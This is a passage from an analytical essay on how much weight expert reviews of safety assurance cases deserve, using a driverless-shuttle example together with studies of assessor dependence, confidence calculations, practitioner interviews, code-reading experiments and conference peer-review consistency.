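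Suppose that the second assessor trained at the same firm, uses the same checklist and overlooks the same faults. She passes all 800 arguments that her colleague passed, so confidence stays at 90%. Most real pairs will fall between these extremes. If she still passes 90% of the sound arguments, and 70% of the unsound ones that her colleague missed, confidence rises to 92%.

Competent assessors should usually agree about sound arguments, so frequent agreement between two assessors is not a sign of a problem. The authority needs to know whether the second assessor would catch what the first one missed.

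Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a related problem in which experts estimate a quantity, such as how often the shuttle will brake hard for no reason. They showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

When n estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. This is because, if each error has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n, while the average of n correlated estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

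| Number of experts | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

With ρ = 0.5, six experts provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that figure above 2. An authority with six similar engineers would therefore gain more from one who works differently than from twenty more like them. This supports the British nuclear regulator's preference for independent checks that use different methods from the supplier's.

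The formula does not apply directly to pass-or-fail verdicts, for which the authority needs conditional probabilities like the 70% above. *Combining Overlapping Information* covers both numerical and yes-or-no judgements by experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. Safety reviewers often share information, since they mostly read documents that the same developer gave them.

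The value of ρ is usually another judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments on how well people assess correlations. Experience with the variables improved performance somewhat, and training in an assessment method could also help. Averaging one person's answers from several methods could improve them further.

Averages can also be unreliable when very large errors are common. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert forecasts with outcomes that later became known. How close one expert's median forecasts came to the truth was only modestly related to how close another's came, which favours combining their opinions. But the percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than a bell curve would predict. Using simulated data, Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*,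 showed that averages of such numbers may never settle on a stable value, however many one collects, whereas the variance formula assumes that they do.

### Measuring the strength of evidence

The authority's final confidence can be a poor guide to what the review contributed. If the authority was 80% confident beforehand, a pass from the reviewer who passes everything leaves it 80% confident. Somebody might then record "high confidence, supported by expert review", even though the review added none of that confidence.

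Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) try to prevent this mistake in *Assurance 2.0* by requiring more explicit reasoning than assurance cases usually contain. Under their framework, authors should make each step deductive where possible, so that the lower claims guarantee the higher one. An argument over a list of hazards, for example, needs evidence that the list is complete. Authors should also search systematically for defeaters, deal with each one, and record any residual doubt, which is a defeater that remains after someone has assessed and accepted its risk.

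For evidence, they recommend asking how well it discriminates between a claim and its opposite, which they call the counterclaim. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for this, called confirmation measures. One, from the statistician I. J. Good, dates back to his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [P(e | c) / P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true. The measure is log 2.25, or about 0.35 in base 10, for a pass from the shuttle's assessor and about −0.78 for a rejection. Values for independent pieces of evidence add up, so two independent passes total 0.70, which is not quite enough to cancel one independent rejection.

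A popular alternative by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim stays between −1 and 1:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A pass from the shuttle's assessor scores (0.9 − 0.4)/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.38, and a rejection scores −0.71. A pass from the accurate reviewer scores 0.80, a pass from the paperwork checker scores 0.06, and a pass from the reviewer who approves everything scores 0. None of these scores depends on how confident the authority was at the start.

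Bloomfield and Rushby think people usually find it easier to estimate the probability of an observation given a claim than the probability of the claim given the observation. They illustrate this with a test oracle, which is whatever engineers use to decide whether a test result is correct. Suppose the engineers checked the oracle extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, a faulty oracle might well have passed the same check, because the check did not cover the new requirements. They conclude that, without further information, the check is worth nothing as evidence.

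They reached that conclusion without assigning a probability, and they advise against assigning one in most cases. Labels such as "low" and "high" are enough for the comparison. For the shuttle, the authority would ask whether the three engineers who walked the route would have signed the same statement if the hazard list had been incomplete. If they walked it during the school holidays, they probably would have signed even if the list omitted hazards at the school crossing.

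Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outsiders as a good defence against confirmation bias, but observe that developers typically consult them only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. They want authors to consider counterclaims throughout, so that the bias does less damage before outsiders are consulted.

### Putting a number on the whole case

One could try to extend this arithmetic to an entire assurance case by assigning a probability to each item of evidence and combining the probabilities at every step to calculate confidence in the main claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve published techniques for calculating this confidence. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain statements depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related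 methods, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it, and one used weighted averages.

Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, changed the inputs to examples from the techniques' inventors to see whether the outputs remained sensible. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results, and the other three lacked a suitable worked example to modify.

One counterexample involves the type of claim on which the shuttle's case depends. The inventors of a belief-network method applied it to an argument that a system was safe because two hazards had been eliminated. They were 85% confident that the hazard list was complete, and the network gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, the network still gave 86.4%, which is too high for someone with almost no confidence in the list.

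In another example, Graydon and Holloway took a case covering 21 hazards and replaced the favourable evidence about one of them with strongly unfavourable evidence. The score for the main claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or how its designers managed the hazards, and the score dropped to 0.08. Favourable evidence about other hazards had therefore masked a serious problem, and the score depended heavily on how the hazards were grouped.

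In a third technique, the analyst answers questions about a hazard log, such as whether a different person verified it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom writes the log while the other checks it independently. The analyst could truthfully give favourable answers, because a record of incompetence is also information on competence. The resulting confidence in the log would be very high. Rules on reviewer independence have the same weakness when nobody checks the reviewers' competence.

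Graydon and Holloway also objected that the inputs have no trustworthy source. Experts would have to supply most of them, and a decision-maker may trust "90%" more than "fairly confident" even if both express the same guess. The evidence for the techniques was thin, consisting of one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used a calculated figure to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

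Bloomfield and Rushby have since changed their methods. They used to multiply their confidence in the lower claims to get their confidence in the higher one or, more cautiously, add up the doubts. A claim that rests on 20 others, each with 95% confidence, then gets 36% by multiplication and 0% by adding doubts. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both always give very low confidence at the top of a large case. Their new method takes account of why a claim has several others beneath it. For instance, confidence can rise when two of them deal with the same concern in different ways.

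In reply to the NASA criticisms, they also say that reviewers should deal with the defeaters and decide whether the argument is logically sound before calculating anything. An argument with 0.1% confidence in its hazard list would fail at that stage. If the list passes, their method multiplies the two confidence levels, so 90% confidence in the handling of the hazards and 85% in the list give 76.5% confidence in safety. With 99.9% confidence in the list, the result is 89.9%. These figures are much more sensible than the belief network's.

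The reply is less convincing on the division of hazards. A method that averages confidence across claims gives 72.5% for two claims at 95% and 50%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten smaller ones at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a natural argument leaves little choice about how to divide it, and because confidence in each smaller claim would usually be lower. That may be true of careful analysts, but a developer who wants a better score has a reason to be less careful. Avoiding known counterexamples also achieves less than demonstrating accuracy, which is what Graydon and Holloway wanted.

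Many practitioners distrust these numbers, and even researchers who work on them make modest claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expect people will often rely on a verbal judgement that the remaining doubts no longer matter. In slides for a panel discussion, NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, presents probabilities as a way to explore trade-offs and leaves the overall verdict to a written statement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adopts Assurance 2.0 partly for its comparative judgements, which could help with deployment decisions even if nobody can put a reliable probability on the main claim.

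A calculation can help even when its inputs aren't trusted, as the shuttle example shows. Suppose the authority knows only that its assessor passes somewhere between 10% and 80% of unsound arguments. Its confidence after a pass could then be anywhere from 97% to 82%. If it needs 95% before it will allow passengers on board, its decision could depend on how often the assessor misses faults, and it can look into that before paying for another opinion. The authority would not have seen this from a single figure of 90%.

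### When an expert's judgement deserves weight

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have regularities that a person can learn, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. A bus driver judging stopping distances meets both conditions, because he brakes hundreds of times a day on familiar roads and finds out within seconds whether he was right.

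Rae and Alexander (2017) argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that people who estimate the risk of major accidents are in a much worse position. They consider three advantages an expert might have over other people: private information, an understanding of causes and a general skill at forecasting. Private information helps little, because major accidents are too rare and too varied to provide a good set of comparable cases. In an experiment about death rates, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people, even though they work with the subject regularly. When the answer is not known until later, experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

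Some people are unusually good forecasters in general, but the evidence for this comes mostly from competitions to predict political and other newsworthy events. The organisers could identify the best forecasters because they soon learned what had happened. Nobody can identify the best forecasters of driverless-shuttle disasters in the same way.

Understanding causes is the most promising of the three. Rae and Alexander think it plausible that experts' opinions deserve special weight on well-understood, local causal mechanisms, such as the behaviour of a loaded structure or the spread of a fire. An engineer can work out whether the shuttle's brakes will overheat on the hill below the hospital, but has no comparable method for predicting how often its software will misjudge a pedestrian in a situation nobody has thought of.

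The other difficulty is that people who estimate the very low failure rates in safety standards never learn how accurate they were, because nobody can demonstrate such rates, even at SIL 1 of IEC 61508. Rae and Alexander conclude that an expert's risk figure is an endorsement of the design and of the process behind it. If an assessor reports one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the authority should treat the figure as strong approval rather than as a measurement.

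The way a client asks for an estimate can make it less accurate. Experts tend to stay too close to the first number they see, so an authority should not show an assessor the company's calculated risk before she has made her own estimate. Experts also give too much weight to the part of a problem that is described in the most detail. If the briefing contains 40 pages on sensor failures and one on the remote operators, the estimate will probably reflect mainly sensor failures. Letting assessors look for their own information reduces this effect.

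One method tries to make up for the lack of feedback by testing experts on questions whose answers the organisers know, then giving more weight in the combined estimate to those who do well. Critics object that this mainly rewards skill at expressing uncertainty, which a person who knows little about the subject may also have. Defenders reply that they want to measure this skill and that it should carry over to questions whose answers are unknown. According to Rae and Alexander, the argument was still going on 25 years after the method appeared.

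Predictions of a new technology's rate of fatal crashes almost certainly fail both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. There are few comparable shuttles, a software update can change the behaviour of all of them overnight, and years may pass before anyone can check a prediction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar objection to forecasts of human extinction from AI, warning that a probability is not authoritative in itself.

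But novelty is only part of the problem. People who assess conventional nuclear plants also seldom get feedback on their estimates of catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare. Novelty mainly removes the regularity, since experience with older machines may no longer apply. Some events on a new driverless shuttle are also frequent enough to learn from. If it brakes sharply for no reason twice a day, an engineer who predicts the effect of a software change will find out within a week whether she was right. Her predictions about braking could then deserve considerable weight. She would need a separate argument to link sharp braking to deaths, and the reasons for doubting forecasts of catastrophe would apply to that argument.

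### Finding a flaw

Most reviewers of a safety argument look for mistakes rather than forecast a failure rate, and other people can often check what they find. If an assessor says that the simulator ran an earlier version of the driving software, the company can quickly look up the version number. The assessor then learns whether she was right, and the authority doesn't have to trust her expertise.

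Rae and Alexander describe "Eureka" problems, in which the right answer is obvious once somebody has found it, so that person can easily persuade the rest of a group. They point out that risk estimation is different, because someone with the wrong number may be just as persuasive as someone with the right one. Many flaws in arguments seem much closer to Eureka problems. People may need an hour to notice that the company generated its test trips from its own hazard list, but the circularity is hard to deny once somebody has pointed it out.

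This affects how an authority should combine several opinions. For estimates of a quantity, Rae and Alexander find that simple averages usually do as well as more complicated methods. When assessors are looking for flaws, averaging or voting throws away the most useful information. Suppose three independent assessors have the same error rates as the assessor above. A majority would pass an unsound argument 35% of the time, but all three would pass it only 6% of the time. If confidence starts at 80%, a majority pass raises it to 92% and a unanimous pass to 98%.

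Requiring unanimity would block 27% of sound arguments, because at least one of the three assessors would reject them. The authority can reduce that share by asking each objector for reasons and giving the company a chance to answer them. The company should often be able to rebut a mistaken objection, but a correct one should stand even if only one assessor thought of it.

When an assessor reports a flaw, the authority can check it, but when she reports finding none, the authority has to ask how often she would have found one. She may not know. Clients could find out by giving assessors arguments with known faults, which is much easier than waiting for accidents to reveal what they missed.

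When a technology is new, some kinds of flaw are affected more than others in how hard they are to find. Circular reasoning looks the same in a safety case for a driverless shuttle as in one for a railway signal. To notice a missing hazard, an assessor has to know what can go wrong, and for a new machine that knowledge may not exist yet. An assessor who has never seen a driverless shuttle could still spot outdated simulator software. She is much less likely to think of a hazard that only driverless shuttles create, and her report would read the same whether or not such a hazard existed.

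## What practitioners say about review

Few engineers seem to calculate how much a reviewer's verdict should raise their confidence. For *How Do Practitioners Gain Confidence in Assurance Cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people from several industries who had worked on real assurance cases. All 19 had used peer or independent review, but only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

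### Nineteen interviews

Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks. Two analysts labelled passages in the transcripts by topic, which made it possible to count how many participants had raised each topic.

| What participants reported | Number out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Had used peer or independent review to gain confidence | 19 |
| Had used defeaters | 12 |
| Had used checklists | 9 |
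| Described checking each step of the reasoning | 5 |
| Had used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Viewed quantitative methods negatively | 13 |

Everyone used review, but only five people described going through an argument step by step, which is roughly what Kelly's procedure requires. Some of the other 14 may also do this but not have mentioned it. Others may read a safety case for a general impression, or check only the parts they know best.

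The unanimous use of review is weak evidence that it works, because many standards make it compulsory and engineers would use it whatever they thought of it. Engineers also hear about the faults that reviewers catch but seldom about the ones reviewers miss, so they will tend to think well of review even if misses are common.

The other counts are less certain than they look. Even if the 19 had been a random sample of practitioners, 12 users of defeaters would be consistent with a true share of about 38% to 84%. The 19 came from the professional networks of assurance researchers, and people in those networks have probably heard more about defeaters than most engineers.

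### Talking to the authors

One participant said open discussion between reviewers and authors was the best way to gain qualitative confidence, meaning confidence expressed in words rather than as a number. Another thought that people trust peer review too much.

There is a good case for reviewers and developers to talk to each other. Yu and colleagues point out that most reviewers know much less about a system than its developers do, and that authors may wrongly assume reviewers share their knowledge. Suppose a reviewer objects that the driverless shuttle might lose its radio link and stop on a railway crossing. An engineer can quickly tell her that the route has no railway crossing, and she can move on to something more useful.

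The same engineer might tell her, just as confidently, that ambulances never reverse out of the hospital bay. If she believes him, she will probably stop thinking about ambulances. Her verdict then depends partly on his knowledge, and if he is wrong and has talked to all the reviewers, they may all share his mistake. A client could keep some of the benefits of both arrangements by having reviewers write down their objections before meeting the authors.

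The sceptical participant may have agreed with all of this. Discussion could be the best method available and still be overrated. Neither participant could tell whether it was, because neither was in a position to know how many faults reviewers miss.

### The team that found 25 problems

One team in these interviews reported that after it began to search deliberately for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that nobody had seen before.

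The team had prepared its earlier safety cases without this search. Unless those systems were much simpler, the earlier cases probably contained similar problems that the approvers missed, so the approvals deserved less weight than people gave them at the time. The earlier systems may still have been safe, but without the search the team could not have known whether any problems were gaps in the argument or faults in the design.

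The figure of 25 is not enough to work out how often the team's usual checks failed, because that also depends on how many problems those checks had already found. If they had found 75 of the same kind in that case, they had missed at least a quarter, and if they had found only 25, at least half. These are minimums because the search for defeaters will have missed some problems too. No one gave a comparable team the same number of extra hours for ordinary review, which might also have found some of the 25.

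Published assurance cases suggest that searches for defeaters are less common. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reviewed papers from 2004 to 2024, many of which contained partial assurance cases with no mention of defeaters. It had only six safety arguments to analyse, even including the researchers' own about small drones. Companies may look for defeaters but not publish them because the results can be embarrassing. It is also possible that the 12 users among the 19 participants are unusual.

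### Barriers

Participants gave several reasons why they or their colleagues did not assess confidence more thoroughly. One was the labour of thinking of each defeater, investigating it and writing an answer that may raise new doubts.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is based on a review in which six people each spent about one day a week for three months examining a single safety case from an AI developer, or about four person-months in total. If the shuttle company updated its driving software every month, two more versions would come out before a team working at that pace finished reviewing the first. Someone would have to judge what had changed in each version so that the company could limit the review to those changes.

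Subjectivity was another barrier. Two competent people can read the same evidence and disagree about whether it is enough, and a client who sees only one verdict can't tell how much of it reflects the reviewer rather than the safety case.

Better records would help with this. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers, some from neighbouring fields, and concluded that engineers still handle defeaters ad hoc and document them inconsistently. They derived 16 criteria for a good record and designed a standard card to meet them. Each card states who raised the doubt and with what expertise, how they found it, why it matters, which part of the system it affects, and what anyone did about it. The cards also record objections that the team rejected.

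One of their examples is the requirement that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. If the team records only "wind: resolved", a later reviewer has to start again, but if they record that a pilot raised the doubt and that they answered it by limiting the drone's altitude, she can check whether the limit is low enough and still applies.

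Gohar and colleagues also warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit. For instance, a developer could list 50 easy objections, answer them all and present the total as proof of rigour. A card with a stated rationale makes this easier to spot, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the objections were worth raising. The cards are also largely untested, as Gohar and colleagues applied them to two systems and left studies with users to future work.

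Participants also had no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. A team might stop after a whole afternoon without finding a new one, but that could mean that few problems remain or that the team has run out of ideas.

One possible check comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of a population by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. Suppose two teams search the shuttle's safety case separately. The first finds 20 defeaters, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so if it also found half of all the defeaters, there are about 30 in all. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five that neither team has found.

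The estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently and every defeater is about equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others are very hard to find, both teams will find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be large and the estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if both teams know about buses and neither knows about machine learning. The method therefore works worst for the unfamiliar problems of a new technology.

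The last barrier was doubt about whether the assessment can be trusted. A client pays for an assessment because she is unsure about the argument, and she then has to decide how much to trust the assessment. She could commission a second review to check the first, but she would have the same doubt about that one.

### Two older studies and a newer one

For *Evidence Management for Compliance of Critical Systems with Safety Standards*, Nair, de la Vara and colleagues (2015) surveyed 52 practitioners from 15 countries and 11 fields of application. The practitioners reported that they frequently used expert judgement and checklists to assess safety evidence, and that they mostly checked by hand whether it was complete. Their answers agree with those from the later interviews, which involved fewer people, on the main point that people decide whether evidence is good enough largely by looking at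 it.

Checklists take little effort and help reviewers remember what to check. They are less useful for a driverless shuttle, because whoever writes the checklist can include only the failures they already know about.

Nair and colleagues also found that researchers had put much effort into techniques that industry hardly used. Nearly a decade later, quantified confidence fits that description. Of 19 participants, two used it and 13 criticized it. Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples give the critics some support, but researchers continue to propose new calculations. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses revising confidence while a system is operating. It also identifies a limitation of the qualitative approach, in which a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. A reviewer who thinks that two near misses make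 the shuttle's safety case slightly weaker cannot express this with such a defeater.

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people to take part and interviewed the nine who agreed. Two of the nine assessed systems for a US federal certifying agency, so the study includes people who receive safety cases as well as people who write them. One of these assessors valued the clear structure of the cases because it let the agency tell a manufacturer exactly where a problem was. Both said that cases made with commercial tools were usually easier to review. However, a case that is easy to read can still contain a flawed argument.

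Some participants worried that manufacturers have too much freedom over what goes into a safety case. A manufacturer may leave out an awkward subject because of a conflict of interest or confirmation bias. Seven of the nine recommended a stronger safety analysis that involved more kinds of people, including external reviewers. One developer thought that a diverse team should discuss the case and reach agreement, which would raise the team's confidence. Agreement probably would raise confidence, but it is stronger evidence if the members tend to overlook different problems.

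Cheng and colleagues remark that safety researchers often recommend involving diverse experts from early on but that companies rarely do it. This is compatible with all 19 participants having used review, because "peer or independent review" includes a colleague at the next desk reading the finished document. Most of the review they had used may have been of that kind.

Participants also rated the benefits and challenges from 1 to 5. Establishing trust and confidence ranked fifth of seven challenges, behind the size of safety cases, keeping them up to date, the skill needed to write them and the complexity of the systems. That order is weak evidence because so few people gave ratings. The published averages for the benefits, such as 3.86 and 3.71, fit seven completed forms, not nine, and with seven forms, one person choosing one point higher would account for the difference between those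 two averages.

The two participants with the most experience of assurance cases considered them especially valuable for new systems that no regulation covers yet. One, a researcher, said, "You can't regulate something that doesn't exist." This is a reasonable argument for having a safety case.

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), a more recent study of practitioners, covers assurance cases for security. At a large car manufacturer, three groups of four people described how they might use such cases, and interviews then explored the most important uses. One of the imagined users was the person responsible for the company's legal risk. The study also included interviews about medical regulations. Like the older studies, it describes what people want from assurance cases but does not measure how accurately anyone reviews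 them.

### Whether the methods work

The same gap affects research on safety cases as a whole. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. The main earlier investigation of their effectiveness relied entirely on published literature and self-reports from interviews. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes", and the projects differed too much to compare.

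Habli and colleagues, who research safety cases themselves, write that in the worst case, producing a safety case gives engineers the impression that safety cases are valuable and has no other benefit. They don't claim that this is so, and they think there are good reasons to expect safety cases to help, but they point out that favourable interviews with practitioners would look much the same either way. This also applies to review, since all 19 participants could have given the same answers if they had been using a kind of review that missed most faults.

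Interviews are still the right way to learn some things, because only practitioners can say whether a method takes too long or whether they trust it. A method that nobody will use has little practical value, however accurate it is. Habli and colleagues also want researchers to watch engineers at work. Watching reviews might show how many of the people who did not mention checking each step do check it.

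To find out whether safety cases improve safety, researchers would ideally run the same project twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues think senior managers are unlikely to pay for that. Review is much easier to test, because a researcher can plant faults in a document, give copies to 20 reviewers and count how many faults each one finds.

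## Experiments on how well reviewers perform

Very few experiments have tested how well reviewers assess safety arguments. Most of the available studies concern related tasks, such as finding faults in computer programs, choosing papers for a conference and measuring pollution from factories. They help answer three questions that interviews could not settle: whether reviewers find real flaws, whether two reviewers of the same work agree, and whether reviewers report differently when somebody else pays them. Each answer deserves more weight the more closely the task studied resembles reading a safety case.

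### Fallacies in three real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report a very small study of people reviewing safety arguments. Two of the four authors separately read three published safety cases and noted wherever the reasoning seemed faulty. One case supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another argued that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste, and the third was a preliminary argument for the safety of European airspace as a whole. For the two aviation cases, the reviewers read only the GSN diagrams, which took up nine and two pages respectively. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

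| Safety case | Found by Reviewer A | Found by Reviewer B | Found by both | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Only eight of the 45 fallacies were on both original lists, partly because the reviewers counted differently. The separation case used the same weak inference 15 times. Reviewer B flagged every instance, while Reviewer A flagged only the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 31 fallacies, five of which both reviewers found. The overlap is roughly one in six either way. A client who had hired only Reviewer B would have learned of 12 of the 31.

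The ecologists' method from the previous section gives an estimate of 24 × 12 / 5, or about 58 fallacies, so the two reviewers together would have missed about 27. This estimate is unreliable because some of the fallacies are matters of judgement. For example, each reviewer found two instances of ambiguous or misleading language in the separation case, but not the same two. A reviewer who reads a vague sentence and considers it clear enough has not overlooked it in the way they might overlook a missing test result.

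Other fallacies were more definite. In the separation case, four premises supported the claim that flight crew training was valid, but only one concerned validity. The other three only stated that parts of the training programme had a specification. Both reviewers caught the fallacy in one version of the whole-airspace argument, which inferred that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions.

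The waste case relied on a panel of experts to choose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues objected that some experts might have suggested scenarios that the panel wrongly left out. They recommended that the argument mention some of the excluded scenarios and explain why the panel rejected them. The shuttle company could use the minutes of its hazard workshop to do the same.

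Neither reviewer needed to know much about aviation or geology, because the team had picked cases that outsiders could follow and judged the form of the arguments rather than the safety of the systems. The results are therefore some evidence of how well people spot irrelevant premises, but very little evidence of how well they spot missing hazards. Reviewer A, who had more experience with logic, found a greater variety of fallacies, so training in argument may help people spot irrelevant premises. But with only two reviewers, the difference could easily have come from something other than their experience with logic.

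Greenwell and colleagues used what they learned to compile a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers. One of them, arguing from ignorance, applies directly to the shuttle. A developer commits it by claiming that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any. The same argument is acceptable if the developer can cite a sufficiently exhaustive search that found none. The team planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would try to pick out faulty safety arguments, some with the list and some without it, but the paper contains no trial results.

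### Reading code and running it

Nobody knew how many fallacies those three safety cases contained, so nobody could calculate what share the reviewers found. That share is much easier to calculate for computer programs. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985; journal version 1987) had 74 people search short programs for faults that the researchers had already catalogued. Forty-two were advanced students and 32 were professionals from NASA and a contractor, with an average of ten years' experience. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total, some made by the original programmers and some planted.

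Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did, built up a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and checked the program's behaviour without seeing the code. In structural testing, they wrote inputs intended to make the program execute every statement, and only then received the specification to check the output.

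The professionals worked on programs with seven, nine and twelve faults. The table's last column gives the correlation between the share of faults participants thought they had found and the share they actually found, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Method | Average faults found per program | Correlation of self-estimate with result |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 0.79 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | None |
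| Structural testing | 3.25 | 0.57 |

Among the professionals, reading did best, even though they were mainly used to functional testing and the programs had no explanatory comments. Readers also found more faults per hour. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did about equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group there was no reliable difference between the methods. *A comparison of software verification techniques* (1985), from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, reports the same ranking as the professionals' results, but it appears to describe the same trial, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

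Across the three methods, the professionals found 50% of the faults and believed they had found 75%. If a safety argument had one serious flaw, and reviewers found such flaws as often as these people found faults in programs, half of the reviewers would pass the argument. Code readers' estimates of how well they had done correlated highly with their actual results, much more so than functional testers' estimates did. This is encouraging for a client who asks an assessor to estimate how many faults the review missed, but the correlation shows only that the more successful readers gave higher estimates. Nearly all the estimates could still have been too high.

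On average, the testers' inputs exposed 68% of the faults, and the testers noticed 70% of those. For the other 30%, they accepted the program's wrong output, so this form of testing also depended on the tester's judgement.

The methods found different faults. Readers were better than either group of testers at finding mistakes in how one part of a program used another, and functional testers were better at finding mistakes that sent the program down the wrong path. A client paying for two checks would probably gain more from one reading and one test than from two readings. The most senior professionals found more faults than the others, but the number of faults people found was only weakly related to their years in the profession.

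A code reader has a large advantage over a safety case reviewer because she can check the program against a specification. Basili and Selby included no faults in the specifications themselves. A reviewer looking for hazards that the shuttle company overlooked has no document that lists the right answers, so these detection rates are probably too optimistic for that part of her work. They may be a fair guide to the part in which she compares documents, for example to check that the test report is for the current version of the software.

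### Two committees for the same paper

Conference organisers have studied agreement on a much larger scale. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences, and volunteer reviewers help decide which papers it accepts. For the 2014 conference, the organisers sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they explain in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Each paper had at least three reviewers in each committee. The committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

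The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 10% of its submissions, which was a larger sample because the field had grown. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers. It estimates that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the organisers reran the review process.

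Disagreement about 23% of submissions can change almost half of the list of accepted papers, because the list is much shorter than the pool of submissions. Suppose that two committees each accept 250 of 1,000 papers and disagree about 230. Each committee then accepts 115 papers that the other rejects, which is 46% of its list. If the committees drew lots, they would disagree about 375 papers on average, and 75% of each list would change. The committees in the example do considerably better than chance, but a paper accepted by one has only a 54% chance of being accepted by the other. Rejections are more stable, because the other committee would accept only 115 of the 750 rejected papers, or 15%. The analysis by Beygelzimer and colleagues suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the process more arbitrary.

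Disagreement also gives a minimum error rate. If every paper had a correct verdict, one of the two committees would be wrong whenever they disagreed, so 23% disagreement would imply an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The true rate could be much higher, because both committees can make the same mistake. Likewise, if two assessors disagree about whether the shuttle's safety argument is sound, the authority knows that one of them is wrong.

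The 2014 organisers later compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. The organisers concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. That pattern would be useful in safety work, where a reviewer's main job is to catch bad arguments. However, citations measure influence, and researchers sometimes cite a paper heavily because it is wrong.

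These committees also had to choose among acceptable papers because a conference has limited room, whereas a regulator can accept every sound safety case it receives. People can also reasonably disagree more about whether research is interesting than about whether a brake test used the right vehicle. Safety assessors would therefore probably agree more often than these committees on definite flaws, and perhaps about as often on whether the evidence as a whole is enough.

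### Expert panels with an answer key

When experts estimate quantities, organisers can check at least some of their answers against the truth. The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's method of test questions, which Rae and Alexander discuss. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below her low value, a 50% chance that it is below her middle value, and a 5% chance that it is above her high value.

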